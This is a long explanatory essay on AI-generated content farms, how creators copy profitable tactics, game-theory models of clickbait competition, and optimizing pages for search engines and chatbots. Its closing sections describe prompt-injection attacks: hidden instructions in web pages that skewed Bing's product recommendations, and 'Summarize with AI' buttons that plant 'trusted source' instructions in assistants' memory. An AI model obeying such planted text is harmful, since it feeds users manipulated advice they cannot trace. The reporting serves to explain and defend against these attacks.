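Operators with image generators no longer needed stock animations or actors. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median Page had 71,000 followers. At least 43 Pages posted images of houses or cabins, 25 of children and 10 of Jesus. Some Pages sent visitors to content farms, and others tried to sell products that didn't exist.

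The captions are the best evidence of copying. Pages with no visible connection used the same phrases, such as "Made it with my own hands", beside pictures of people with carvings or cakes. Such a caption is a gaming trick, a change that raises engagement while making the content worse for users. It draws congratulations for a person who isn't real. One Page put the phrase on a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, and the post received 209,000 engagements. The phrase makes no sense with that picture, so the operator had probably copied it because it worked elsewhere.

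DiResta and Goldstein also found that several older Pages, which had mainly posted links with clickbait titles, switched to AI images and posted more often, perhaps because their owners believed that Facebook's recommendations favored pictures. Facebook had meanwhile begun to show people more posts from Pages they didn't follow, which made it easier for a Page to reach strangers. These posts rose from 8% of views in its main feed in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023.

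DiResta and Goldstein found many of the Pages by searching for repeated captions, so their sample was bound to contain a lot of copying. An operator who came up with the idea of using AI images independently and wrote original captions would have been harder to find. DiResta and Goldstein also didn't interview any operators, so they had to infer motives from what the Pages did.

### Supplements on TikTok Shop, 2026

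Harry Chang, a New Zealander who made videos for Rosabella, the supplement brand that matched its AI presenters to the age of its customers, recently explained on camera what he had copied. According to 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, Chang took a script from an account called "liverboosthub11" and added the suggestion that people in Asia or Africa had long used the product. In Alchian's terms, this is imitation with a small mutation. In the video, an AI-generated woman delivered the script on a stage while a second one in a surgical mask pointed up at her. It got 1.3 million views, and Chang claimed to have made $67,420 from it.

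Sellers had faked endorsements for years. Media Matters reported in 2021 on accounts that edited their supplements into real people's weight-loss videos, sometimes with stock photos of doctors. By 2023, TikTok merchants were using deepfake doctors, and sellers later generated entire influencers. AI made this profitable deception cheaper and let one person fake every role in it.

It is unclear how far Rosabella directed this. In February 2026 a competitor called Humann sued the brand's owner, Ambrosia Brands, alleging that Ambrosia had coached creators on the chat service Discord to make ads with fake doctors. Ambrosia replied that Humann had stated no facts showing that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what the creators did. If Humann is right, the hundreds of videos are partly the work of one company; otherwise, they come from many sellers who copied each other for commissions.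 Either way, a firm linked to Rosabella's founder asked in a job listing for ten AI videos a day, "following our preset scripts and styles".

### Courses, templates and ready-made tools

Many people teach their profitable tactics even though every imitator is a competitor, partly because teaching brings in its own income. While fires burned in January 2025, an account that posted AI-generated wildfire videos advertised a $19.99 course with the promise of $5,000 a month. 404 Media found that the account used screenshots of those videos as proof of success. The teacher could earn $5,000 a month by selling about 250 courses each month, even if no student earned anything. Most claims about earnings in this business are advertisements, so they are weak evidence of what the tactics earn.

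A brand that pays commissions has another motive, because it profits from each additional seller. Rosabella's founder boasted of paying creators over $400,000 in one month.

The teachers' instructions can be very specific. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes an Indian instructor, Gyan Abhishek, standing at a giant touch screen and analyzing AI pictures of starving people. He explains which emotions they stir, claims that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, and promises to show how to generate more. According to Gizmodo, the same investigation found Telegram channels and shared Google drives full of finished videos. In China, Tang and Wikström interviewed a man called Xiaonan who had lost his job at an internet company and now runs six TikTok accounts. For a fee, he gives members of a chat group his best prompts, headlines and hashtags, along with ways around the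 platforms' rules. Many of his students are housewives, college students or people without work.

404 Media found other vendors offering TikTok spammers templates, stock clips and even accounts. Gizmodo reported that soon after Google released its Veo 3 video generator, coaches were charging $49 a month to teach people how to profit from it. Beginners can therefore buy the results of other people's experiments instead of running their own.

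Students may go on to experiment themselves. The ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) summarizes fieldwork among Chinese video makers between 2023 and 2025. The makers study what has already gone viral, test variations, drop the failures and mass-produce the rest, often at more than 50 videos a week.

People can post harmful content without caring about its message. In Sri Lanka, Geeth Sooriyapura ran an online academy that taught students to earn money on Facebook. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) connects the academy to 128 Facebook pages and groups with 1.6 million followers, most of which posted hostile material about migrants in Britain. In its training videos, the academy recommended political subjects because they go viral fastest. Some pages occasionally posted in favor of immigration, which suggests the operators were after money.

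A devout Muslim in Pakistan earned about $1,500 a month from one Facebook page of anti-Muslim AI videos for British viewers (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop*, 2026). He told reporters he had paid other creators to teach him and watched YouTube tutorials. He said his English was too poor to understand the posts, though the Bureau doubts he could have missed what the pictures showed. He now has students of his own and says he teaches them for free.

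### Telling copying from rediscovery

Two sellers may use the same profitable tactic because it works, so the tactic alone is weak evidence of where they got it. Shared mistakes and arbitrary details are stronger evidence because nothing rewards them. The pages in the Sri Lankan network wrote "fallow" for "follow", misused the verb "to be" in the same way and described themselves as "gaming video creators". ISD also found near-identical ads and shared administration of groups, and the academy's videos showed some of the same pages. In Veles, Hughes and Waismel-Manor checked the Facebook friends of 13 fake-news producers and found Ceselkoski on every list.

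Signs that people discovered a tactic independently include different wording, separate locations and a history of failed attempts. Jestin Coler, a registered Democrat who ran an American company called Disinfomedia, said he had tried writing fake news for liberals, but they never fell for it. He ended up with the same anti-Clinton material as the Macedonians. Coler is better evidence of rediscovery than two teenagers in Veles, who could have told each other what worked. But we have only his word for this, and he could also have seen what was popular on Facebook.

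Often the evidence doesn't show how a tactic spread. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports on "ghost creators" who reach millions of people with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. The similarity suggests a common source, which could be an employer, a course or a much-copied original. The Pakistani operator's page was called Britain Today. Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) reports that the BBC found a page of the same name run from Sri Lanka, but the name is too ordinary to prove a connection.

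Two people who have never met can also get the same idea from the same AI chatbot. The Sri Lankan academy taught students to ask ChatGPT for trending news, and the tutorial that the Pakistani operator followed used Google's Gemini for the same purpose. Posts produced this way may look copied even though neither person has seen the other's work.

How a tactic spreads affects where its spread can be slowed. If hundreds of sellers depend on one course, script library or Discord channel, a platform can close it and make the tactic harder to learn. The same applies to the "Summarize with AI" buttons that some companies use to influence chatbots, if those companies share a supplier. When people get a tactic from a model, the developer can intervene by making the model refuse, though how much refusals slow discovery is a separate question.

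Rediscovery has no such point. In the worked example, the 20,000 attempts produce two successes on average, with a 59% chance of at least two, so stopping the first discoverer would often leave another. If each actor tries 200 variants, the expected number of successes rises to 20, and stopping any one discoverer would make little difference. When experimenting is easy, the case for targeting teachers is weaker, even in markets where most people still learn from them.

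Closing a source also doesn't stop people who have already learned from it. Google and Facebook suspended accounts in Veles after the election, and CNN found operators buying children's Facebook accounts for €2 each and changing the names to sound American. 404 Media reported on a TikTok account that used AI slideshows about North Korea to sell an anti-aging supplement. TikTok deleted it, but within days another account was doing the same, with one video at more than 3 million views. The second account may have belonged to the same seller, a copyist or someone who had the idea independently, but whoever ran it could still earn a commission on the supplement.

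## What game theory predicts when creators compete for engagement

Copying explains how a tactic spreads, but not where a market ends up. Researchers can study that with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They specify what each creator can make, what it takes to make it and what it earns, then look for an equilibrium, in which every creator has adjusted to all the others. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract an audience with good work, with tricks such as clickbait, or with both. The model doesn't include generative AI, but several models from 2025 and 2026 do.

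### Two items and one recommendation

Suppose a platform has to recommend one of two items. An item's engagement equals its quality plus its tricks, and its value to the user equals its quality minus its tricks. The creator's effort equals quality plus a quarter of the tricks, because writing a sensational headline takes less work than checking facts.

| Item | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to user | Cost |
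|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |

If the platform ranks by engagement, B wins. It costs less to make but gives the user only a quarter of the value, an example of Goodhart's law.

This example shows the incentive, but both creators can still do better, so it is not the equilibrium. With the 4 units that went into A, its creator could have made an item with 3.2 units of quality and 3.2 of tricks. That item would score 6.4 and easily beat B, and its value to the user would be zero. Any more tricks would make the value negative, and the user would leave.

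### The full game

In the full model, two or more creators each make one item. Each chooses a level on a "costly" dimension, which is quality, and on a "cheap" one, which is tricks. Both raise engagement, but only quality makes users better off. Tricks are cheap in the sense that an extra point of engagement costs less through tricks than through quality. In the version that Immorlica and colleagues use most,

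value to user = quality − tricks/*t* + *α*

cost to creator = quality + *γ* × tricks.

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, *α* is the value of an item that nobody put any effort into, and *γ* sets the price of tricks. The two-item example has *t* = 1, *α* = 0 and *γ* = 0.25. The game has four stages:

1. All creators choose their items at the same time.
2. A user arrives, whose tolerance for tricks is random.
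3. The platform, which knows this user's tolerance, sets aside any item whose value to the user would be negative. It recommends the item with the highest engagement score among the rest and breaks ties at random.
4. The user consumes the item if its value is at least zero.

An appearance in front of the user is worth 1 to a creator, so the expected payoff is the chance of being shown minus the cost of the item. Creators pay that cost even if nobody sees their work. (The items in the example cost more than 1 only because larger numbers are easier to read.)

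If a creator always made the same item, a rival could make one that scored slightly higher and take the whole audience. In equilibrium, creators therefore vary what they make at random. With two creators and the example's settings, each picks a budget uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and spends it so that quality equals tricks. An item with a budget of 0.6 then beats the rival's item 60% of the time. Every budget breaks even on average, so neither creator can gain by switching budgets.

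### Why quality and tricks rise together

Immorlica and colleagues prove that in their model, if all users have the same tolerance for tricks and tricks take at least some effort to add, then of any two items that creators make in equilibrium, the one with more tricks has at least as much quality. The market therefore doesn't divide into honest, careful work and worthless clickbait. Users leave when an item's value to them drops below zero, so a creator who adds tricks has to add enough quality to keep them, and has no reason to add more. Ceselkoski's advice in Veles that a page should be 80% true follows the same logic. If users differ in tolerance, the pattern still holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

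The paper also tests this pattern on data from a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalized feed and in a chronological one. It uses readers' ratings of how angry each author seemed as a proxy for tricks, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalized feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

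These correlations are weak, and they could arise simply because people like emotional tweets. Likes are a form of engagement, so anger may attract them without making the tweet any better. Likes also rose with many other emotions, including pleasant ones that wouldn't count as tricks. In the personalized feed, the correlation was 0.13 for all tweets, but only 0.09 among political tweets and 0.05 among non-political tweets, so part of the overall correlation probably reflects a general difference between the two groups. The data are consistent with the theorem, but they are about equally consistent with the simpler explanation.

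### Why costlier tricks can lower quality

In this model, discouraging tricks by making them take more resources lowers the average quality of what users consume, at least when all users have the same tolerance. Creators still need tricks to win, and competition uses up their resources either way, so they have less left for quality.

In the two-creator example, the recommended item has an average quality of 0.67 if tricks take no effort, 0.53 if *γ* is 0.25 and 0.44 if *γ* is 0.5. Ranking by quality alone would also give 0.67, so engagement ranking matches it here only when tricks take no effort. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would no longer have to work out how to game them.

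That advice is sound only if quality is the goal. In the example, creators use more tricks as quality rises, and the value to the user stays at zero whatever tricks cost. If *α* is 0.5 instead of 0, so that even an effortless item is worth something, raising *γ* from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers average quality from 0.43 to 0.28 but slightly raises the average value to users, from 0.003 to 0.010. A platform that published its formula might get better-researched articles under more manipulative headlines, leaving its readers no better off.

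The result also depends on users being alike. When they differ widely, a creator has to aim at one group and can win only a small share of the audience, so there is less reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with *N* kinds of user and free tricks in which average quality is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. If users are varied enough, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking, so a platform that cares only about advertising income might have reason to abandon engagement ranking.

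### Why random recommendation can serve users better

The paper proves that if users are alike and *α* is positive, they are strictly better off when a platform picks at random among acceptable items than when it ranks items by engagement. The table applies the paper's formulas to two creators, with *t* = 1, *γ* = 0.25 and *α* = 0.5.

| The platform ranks by | Average quality | Average tricks | Average value to user |
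|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

When items are recommended at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances of being shown, so creators put in none, and each item is worth 0.5 to users. Under engagement ranking, creators make better items but keep adding tricks until the items are worth almost nothing to users.

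The outcome for users depends heavily on *α*, which is plausibly positive on a network where people post holiday photos for their friends, since users enjoy those even though nobody worked hard on them. If effortless posts are mostly unwanted filler, *α* is zero or less, and users gain nothing from either system. Random choice is also no longer guaranteed to do better when users differ. Immorlica and colleagues give examples with two kinds of user in which engagement ranking does better and others in which it does worse. Ranking by quality does best in the table, but no platform can observe quality directly.

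### When users cannot tell good from bad

These results all assume that users know an item's value to them before they consume it. This is often false of clickbait, which works because people find out too late. Suppose the example also included an item C, with no quality and 6 units of tricks. It would score 6, cost 1.5 and have a value of −6. In the model, the platform excludes C because no user would accept it. If users could judge it only after opening it, C would beat both A and B at less than half the cost of either. The creator would not need any quality to support the tricks, so quality and tricks would no longer be linked. French AI news sites are closer to this case, because a visitor who discovers that an article is worthless has already seen the ad.

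In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption by making judgment take effort. Producers choose whether to put effort into their items, and they earn the same per view either way. Users can pick items at random or make an effort to seek out the good ones. Both groups gradually move toward whichever choice is earning more, much as in Alchian's account of imitation.

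If each user views *K* items, which make up a share *σ* of everything on offer, and a good item is worth *b* more than a bad one, the most that a user can ever gain by being selective is

*K* × (1 − *σ*) × *b*.

If selectivity costs more than this, no user is selective, good producers get no extra views for their effort, and quality collapses. In one of the paper's examples, users view 10 of 20 items and *b* is 1, so selectivity is worth at most 5. It costs 10, so the market collapses from any starting point. Higher pay per view would not prevent the collapse, because bad items would earn the higher rate too.

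When being selective takes little effort, a few selective users can support a lot of good work. In another of the paper's examples, *b* is 3 and the effort of being selective is set at 2. The market settles with about 93% of producers making good items, although only about 4% of the 100 users are selective. Those users, fewer than four in total, bring each good item about two extra views, which exactly offsets the extra effort of making it. The market can still collapse if it starts with too few good producers and selective users.

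Chujyo and colleagues suggest tentatively that generative AI could push platforms toward collapse, because a larger volume of material makes good items harder to find. The formula alone doesn't imply this. If people keep viewing ten items while the number on offer grows from 20 to 1,000, *σ* falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the most they can gain from selectivity nearly doubles. This market would move closer to collapse only if AI more than about doubled the effort of finding good items. That could easily happen, but the model takes this effort as given, so it doesn't predict whether it would.

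### When production is nearly free

AI lowers creators' costs, but in the clickbait game lower costs alone don't help users. If quality and tricks both cost 90% less in the two-creator example, creators would still spend all their expected winnings on competing. They would make ten times as much of each, and the value to the user would remain zero. Users would gain if quality became cheaper than tricks per point of engagement, because creators would then have no reason to use tricks. A language model can help with both research and headlines, so the effect depends on which of the two it makes cheaper.

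*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) examines a different problem, in which AI items are as good as human ones but don't match what people want. The model covers variations on a single request, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, where one person may want a Shiba Inu and another a poodle. A human creator makes the kind of picture they like, at a cost. A creator who uses AI has no cost and gets a random picture from the AI's output, which includes too many of some kinds and too few of others. An item earns more when fewer others compete for the same viewers.

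Before AI, human creators cover every taste in proportion to demand, provided that the pay covers their costs. Once AI is available, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand. Content for a neglected taste pays extra because it is scarce, so some creators may still make it by hand, but only until the extra pay just covers their costs. The platform's content then never matches demand exactly unless the AI's output does. If the AI's output is close enough to demand, everybody uses AI in the only equilibrium without special payments.

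The AI can displace human creators without matching a neglected taste very closely. In one example from the paper, half of all viewers have a taste that the AI neglects, and working by hand costs as much as a creator would have earned before AI. Human creators disappear completely once about 14% of the AI's output serves that half. The damage to viewers is modest, though. At 15%, the paper's formula implies that they like about 7% fewer items than before AI. Creators in the model cannot deceive anyone, so the 7% measures only the harm from sameness. The model also leaves out people who put effort into customizing the AI's output.

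A wider choice of AI models doesn't necessarily restore variety, because competing platforms may all choose the same one. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study platforms that each choose one model to offer their users. In their example, two platforms start with different models that suit different groups of users. When a third model with broad appeal becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and users' average satisfaction falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.84.

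AI work may also displace human work even when it is worse. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) assumes that AI production costs a fraction of what human production does and that its quality can be lower or higher. Suppose a human article costs $4 and earns $5, while an AI article costs 20 cents and, being half as good, earns $2.50. The human article makes a profit of $1 and the AI article $2.30, so a publisher would choose the AI article even though readers get half as much from it.

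### Who enters, and with how many items

The clickbait game has a fixed number of creators, but almost anyone can start a content farm. In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) consider a platform that pays out a fixed total while people keep joining. If 1,000 creators share a pool of $1,000, the average reward is $1. Creators can't keep spending more than they earn, so they spend at most $1 each on average. As more people join, spending per item falls toward zero, and average quality falls with it.

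Whether people keep joining depends on how the platform pays. Suppose it pays fixed prizes to the top ten items, and a perfect item would cost more to make than the whole prize pool. If the existing creators are in equilibrium, a newcomer with the same costs can't make a profit at any level of quality. The proof doesn't cover a newcomer with much lower costs, such as someone who uses an AI tool when the others work by hand.

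If the platform instead divides the pool in proportion to quality, whether newcomers enter depends on what it costs them to make something barely acceptable. With a pool of 1 and a total quality of 2 among existing items, anyone whose first bit of quality costs less than 0.5 per unit can profit by joining. AI tools that make mediocre articles cheaper to produce therefore open such a market to newcomers, even if excellent articles cost as much as before.

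These models also give each creator at most one item per round, which is a serious limitation when a few hundred people run 15,000 news sites. If all items are equally good and luck decides which scores highest, an operator who owns 99 out of 100 has a 99% chance of owning the winner. Adding more creators to a model accounts for some of this volume, but it misses that one operator can plan a hundred items together, as a hundred competing creators would not. The theorems therefore predict what goes into each item better than how many items there will be.

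### When one creator's work feeds another's tool

The French AI news sites often paraphrase articles by real journalists, so a reporter's effort also improves competitors' content. Economists call such a benefit to others a spillover. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models this as a game in which the quality of each creator's work depends on everyone's effort, because AI tools learn from existing material or look it up.

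A simplified case of one of their formulas shows the difficulty. Ana reports stories, and Ben uses AI to rework them. Each chooses an effort level from 0 to 1. The quality of Ana's work equals her effort, and the quality of Ben's is half his effort multiplied by Ana's. The platform divides attention in proportion to quality. If both make full effort, Ana's quality is 1 and Ben's is 0.5, so Ana gets two-thirds of the attention. If Ana cuts her effort to 0.1 and Ben keeps his at 1, her quality falls to 0.1 and his to 0.05, so she still gets two-thirds.

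Ana can therefore cut her effort by 90% without losing any readers to Ben, and she can cut it further for the same reason. At zero effort both articles are worthless and the platform splits attention evenly, so she would rather do a tiny amount of work than none. But whatever tiny amount she chooses, a smaller one would leave her slightly better off. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which each person settles on a fixed level of effort. Ohayon and colleagues prove that contests can lack such an equilibrium both when rewards are proportional and when the best item takes everything.

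The problem comes from spillovers combined with competition for shares. In the model, other people's effort also makes a creator's own effort more productive. If Ana's reward depended only on the quality of her own work, as under a payment rule proposed in the paper, Ben's copying would not weaken her incentive. The assumptions about quality come from research on how AI models improve with more data and from earlier economic theory. Nobody has yet measured how much real creators cut back because of spillovers.

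Creators may also be able to refuse to share their work with a platform's AI. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) model creators as choosing both how good to make their work and whether to share it with the platform's AI in return for part of its revenue. They identify conditions under which all creators willingly share, and find a connection to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

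Others may change what they write about. In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, Liu and Zhu (2026) treat AI as a rival source that readers can consult directly. An unreliable AI has no effect. As it improves, publishers must first lower their prices to keep readers. Once it is good enough to attract readers, the first to leave are those whose tastes no publisher closely matches. Publishers then have less reason to provide information that everyone can use, such as whether a product is safe, and more reason to cater to the remaining readers' tastes. The effect is weaker when more publishers compete.

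If the AI also depends on what publishers write, publishers have a further reason to hold back broadly useful information, because it would improve the AI they compete with. Liu and Zhu find that this can make content more polarized before any readers switch to the AI, as long as the AI is already good enough to limit what publishers can charge.

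## Competing to be recommended by search engines and chatbots

A publisher who loses readers to a chatbot can try to become one of the sources the chatbot cites. Site owners have competed for search rankings in much the same way since the 1990s. A search engine can't directly measure whether a page is good, so it scores pages on features that good pages tend to have. Site owners work out what those features are and add them to their pages. The features then stop being reliable signs of quality, as Goodhart's law predicts, so the engine's developers switch to others and site owners adapt again.

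Suppose a search engine has 100 pages to rank, 20 of them good, and it judges quality by a sign that appears on 80% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones. The sign then appears on 16 good pages and 8 bad ones, so a page with the sign has a 67% chance of being good. If the owners of bad pages add the sign until 70% of those pages have it, it appears on 56 bad pages and the chance drops to 22%. A page picked at random has a 20% chance of being good, so the sign has become almost useless.

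### Keywords, links and fluent text

Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* describes how marketers responded in the 1990s and 2000s by stuffing popular search terms into their pages, sometimes where visitors couldn't see them. Some showed a page full of keywords to Google's crawler, the program that reads pages for the search engine, and a different page to people.

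Links were harder to fake because they came from other people's sites. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, counted each link to a page as a vote and gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves heavily linked. Link farms exploited this method. Someone who owns a hundred sites can link them to one another so that each looks important, then link them all to the page they want to promote. A useful page with three links from strangers may rank below it. Search engines now discount many such links, but evidently not all, since some of the French operators in Manach's count still run link farms.

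When fluent writing took effort, it was a useful sign that the author knew or cared about the subject. Few people would otherwise write a clear, well-organized page about every kind of anvil. A language model can produce that page with almost no effort, so its fluency is no longer evidence that anyone has tested the anvils it describes.

### Product reviews, 2022–2023

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues followed this contest for about a year. They wrote 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google, which they accessed through the privacy service Startpage. They first collected results in August 2022, then did so about every two weeks from October until September 2023. They also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages simply by how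 well their words match the query.

| Source of pages | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| General collection of English web pages | 2.35% |

The last row exaggerates the problem, because only 7% of the pages in that collection were reviews, compared with more than half of the commercial engines' results. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison, though it also returned fewer reviews than the commercial engines.

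Pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links on average, with an almost perfect correlation (−0.99) between position and the average number of links. But each average covers a huge number of pages, and the number of links on a particular page could not be used to predict its rank. The correlation also does not show that affiliate links raise a page's rank. Owners who earn commissions have a strong reason to invest in SEO, which would produce the same pattern.

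Google's ranking updates removed many spam sites, some immediately and others within two weeks. Some of these sites had begun as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to copied Amazon listings. Affiliate pages slowly returned between updates, but Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. Bing's most link-heavy pages lost almost 70% of their affiliate links between February and August 2023.

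The text of the results became more repetitive on all three engines. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a sign of declining quality, but their measure, the ratio of different words to total words, also falls when pages get longer. The study's evidence on whether search results got worse is therefore mixed.

A companion study of YouTube by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) classified as spam or low quality at least a third of the product-review videos that search engines returned. Both studies concern search results that a person chooses from, whereas in AI search a model does most of the choosing.

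### How an AI answer gets its sources

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of generative engine optimization (GEO) and divides AI search into steps. Site owners can use different methods to influence each step.

| Step | What the system does | What a site owner can try |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Searches the web or answers from memory | Very little |
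| Retrieval | Finds candidate pages | Conventional SEO, such as relevant text and page descriptions |
| Reranking | Keeps the most promising pages and drops the rest | Text that closely matches the likely question |
| Writing | Composes an answer and cites some of the pages | Statistics, quotations and definitions that are easy to reuse |

A page has to get through every step, so

chance of citation = chance of a search × chance that the search finds the page × chance that the answer cites it.

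In one study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT searched the web in 42.2% of trials. If a search finds a particular page 10% of the time, and the answer then cites it half the time, the page's overall chance of being cited is 2.1%. Suppose a rewrite raises the chance that the page is cited once found from 50% to 60%, but lowers the chance that it is found from 10% to 8%. The overall chance falls to 2.0%, even though a test of the citation step alone would show an improvement.

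In SAGEO Arena, an experiment that included retrieval and reranking, rewriting only the main text of pages reduced their presence in the top 20 by about 9% and their final citations by 6%.

Aggarwal and colleagues, who named GEO, tested only the last step, in which the model writes an answer from pages already found. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, with words near the beginning of the answer given more weight. Keyword stuffing lowered the share to 17.7%. The gain from quotations is about 41% in relative terms, and Martinez complains that people often repeat that figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

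Evidence that GEO brings in visitors is weaker still. On one website that Martinez discusses, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owners optimized some of the pages. But visits to the pages they had not optimized grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT.

Site owners also get unreliable feedback. When researchers repeated the same queries two months apart, only 18% of the pages cited in Google's AI summaries overlapped, compared with 45% of the pages in its ordinary results. An owner who edits a page and then sees it cited may credit the edit when the cause was luck. Useless GEO advice can therefore spread too, consistent with Alchian's point about luck.

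### When every site optimizes

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2025) tested GEO rewrites on more than 1,900 queries, on subjects including retail products, video games and news. The rewrites significantly improved a page's place in the order of citations in only 3 of 54 cases. The largest gain, for retail products, averaged 0.36 places. Moving a product to the top of the list that the model received gained it 2.77 places, which suggests that conventional SEO still matters more than GEO.

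Puerto and colleagues then let up to ten competitors use the same rewriting method. The average gain shrank as more of them adopted it and approached zero when they all had. This is largely unavoidable, since ten products can't all move up the same list. If rewriting takes any money or effort, all ten end up slightly worse off than if none had done it.

Each website owner still has a reason to optimize their pages for chatbots. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model five pages per query, so the average page supplied 20% of the answer. They then rewrote between zero and four of a page's rivals. On average across these conditions, an unaltered page supplied 18.0% of the answer, and a page with added statistics supplied 21.7%. When all four rivals had been rewritten, however, pages using any single tactic supplied less than the 20% that an unaltered page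 gets when nobody optimizes.

The best results came from a system that reads the competing pages and picks a combination of tactics to suit them. It won 32.6% of the answer against unaltered rivals, and its share fell by only 11.4% as more rivals optimized. Its rewrites led to answers that covered more key points, but the rewrites' score for faithfulness to the original page dropped from 8.29 to 4.90. Sourirajan and colleagues had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations or figures. They note that their measure can't distinguish an invented figure from a true one that the original page lacked, so the drop suggests the model may have invented material but doesn't show how much.

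Repeated competition gives more reason for concern. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated five rounds in which a seller's software rewrote product pages and the platform responded by warning its model about manipulation. After the early rounds, the rewritten pages got worse, and the model's answers became less useful than they would have been with no rewriting. Small edits had gradually given way to unsupported claims and fabricated details.

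Their mathematical analysis suggests why a platform might fail to stop this. If better pages are also more heavily optimized, penalizing optimization hides good pages too, so the platform does best by weakening the penalty. Immorlica and colleagues' theorem about clickbait gives a reason to expect better pages to be more heavily optimized, since in their model items with more tricks are at least as good as those with fewer.

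Xu and colleagues propose rewarding useful edits as well as penalizing suspicious ones. A rewrite of a page about earbuds would earn credit for making the eight-hour battery life stated in the original more prominent, but none for adding "industry-leading". In their tests, their method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a combined score for resisting manipulation and keeping answers useful. But the credit depends on what the original page claimed, so a seller who lied about the battery from the start would earn it too.

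These are all laboratory results. Martinez found no study showing that a GEO technique has a stable, lasting effect on whether different AI search services find a page on their own.

### Orders hidden in the text

Site owners can also try prompt injection, which means putting instructions for the chatbot in their pages. It works because language models don't reliably separate the material they are reading from the instructions they should follow.

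For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put up 50 web pages about invented products and asked Bing's chatbot and Perplexity, an AI search service, to choose among them. An instruction in tiny white text raised the rate at which Bing recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Bing recommended the real cameras it competed with, from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, 57.9% of the time.

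In another test, four products competed as a growing number of their sellers used hidden instructions. A seller always did better by joining in, but when all four did, each product got fewer recommendations than when none did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike Puerto and colleagues' contest, in which gains and losses roughly canceled out. Total recommendations fell here in part because one of the models, Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything once it found several hidden instructions. The experiment was partly artificial because the chatbots were told to search the researchers' own domain. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began adding more protections to its system.

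Sellers who expect to compete for years might hold back for fear of retaliation. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this as a Prisoner's Dilemma that repeats forever, and concludes that capping the success rate of manipulation does little to reduce the incentive. A simple case shows how that is possible. Suppose manipulation succeeds with probability *p*. A seller who starts it gains *pG* now and later loses *pL* when rivals retaliate. Manipulation pays if

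*pG* > *pL*,

and *p* cancels out. A defense that halves the success rate halves the temptation, but it also halves the punishment that kept sellers honest. It would help more if manipulation were expensive to attempt, because a lower chance of success might then not cover the cost.

### Recommendation poisoning

By February 2026, ordinary companies were trying something similar. Microsoft reported more than 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and food. Its researchers, who call the practice AI recommendation poisoning, found the prompts while reviewing 60 days of links in email traffic.

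The companies put the prompts behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's own AI assistant with the prompt already filled in. The visitor expects a summary, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants now store facts about their users between conversations. If the instruction gets into that memory, it can affect the advice the person receives weeks later on a different subject, and the person may not know why.

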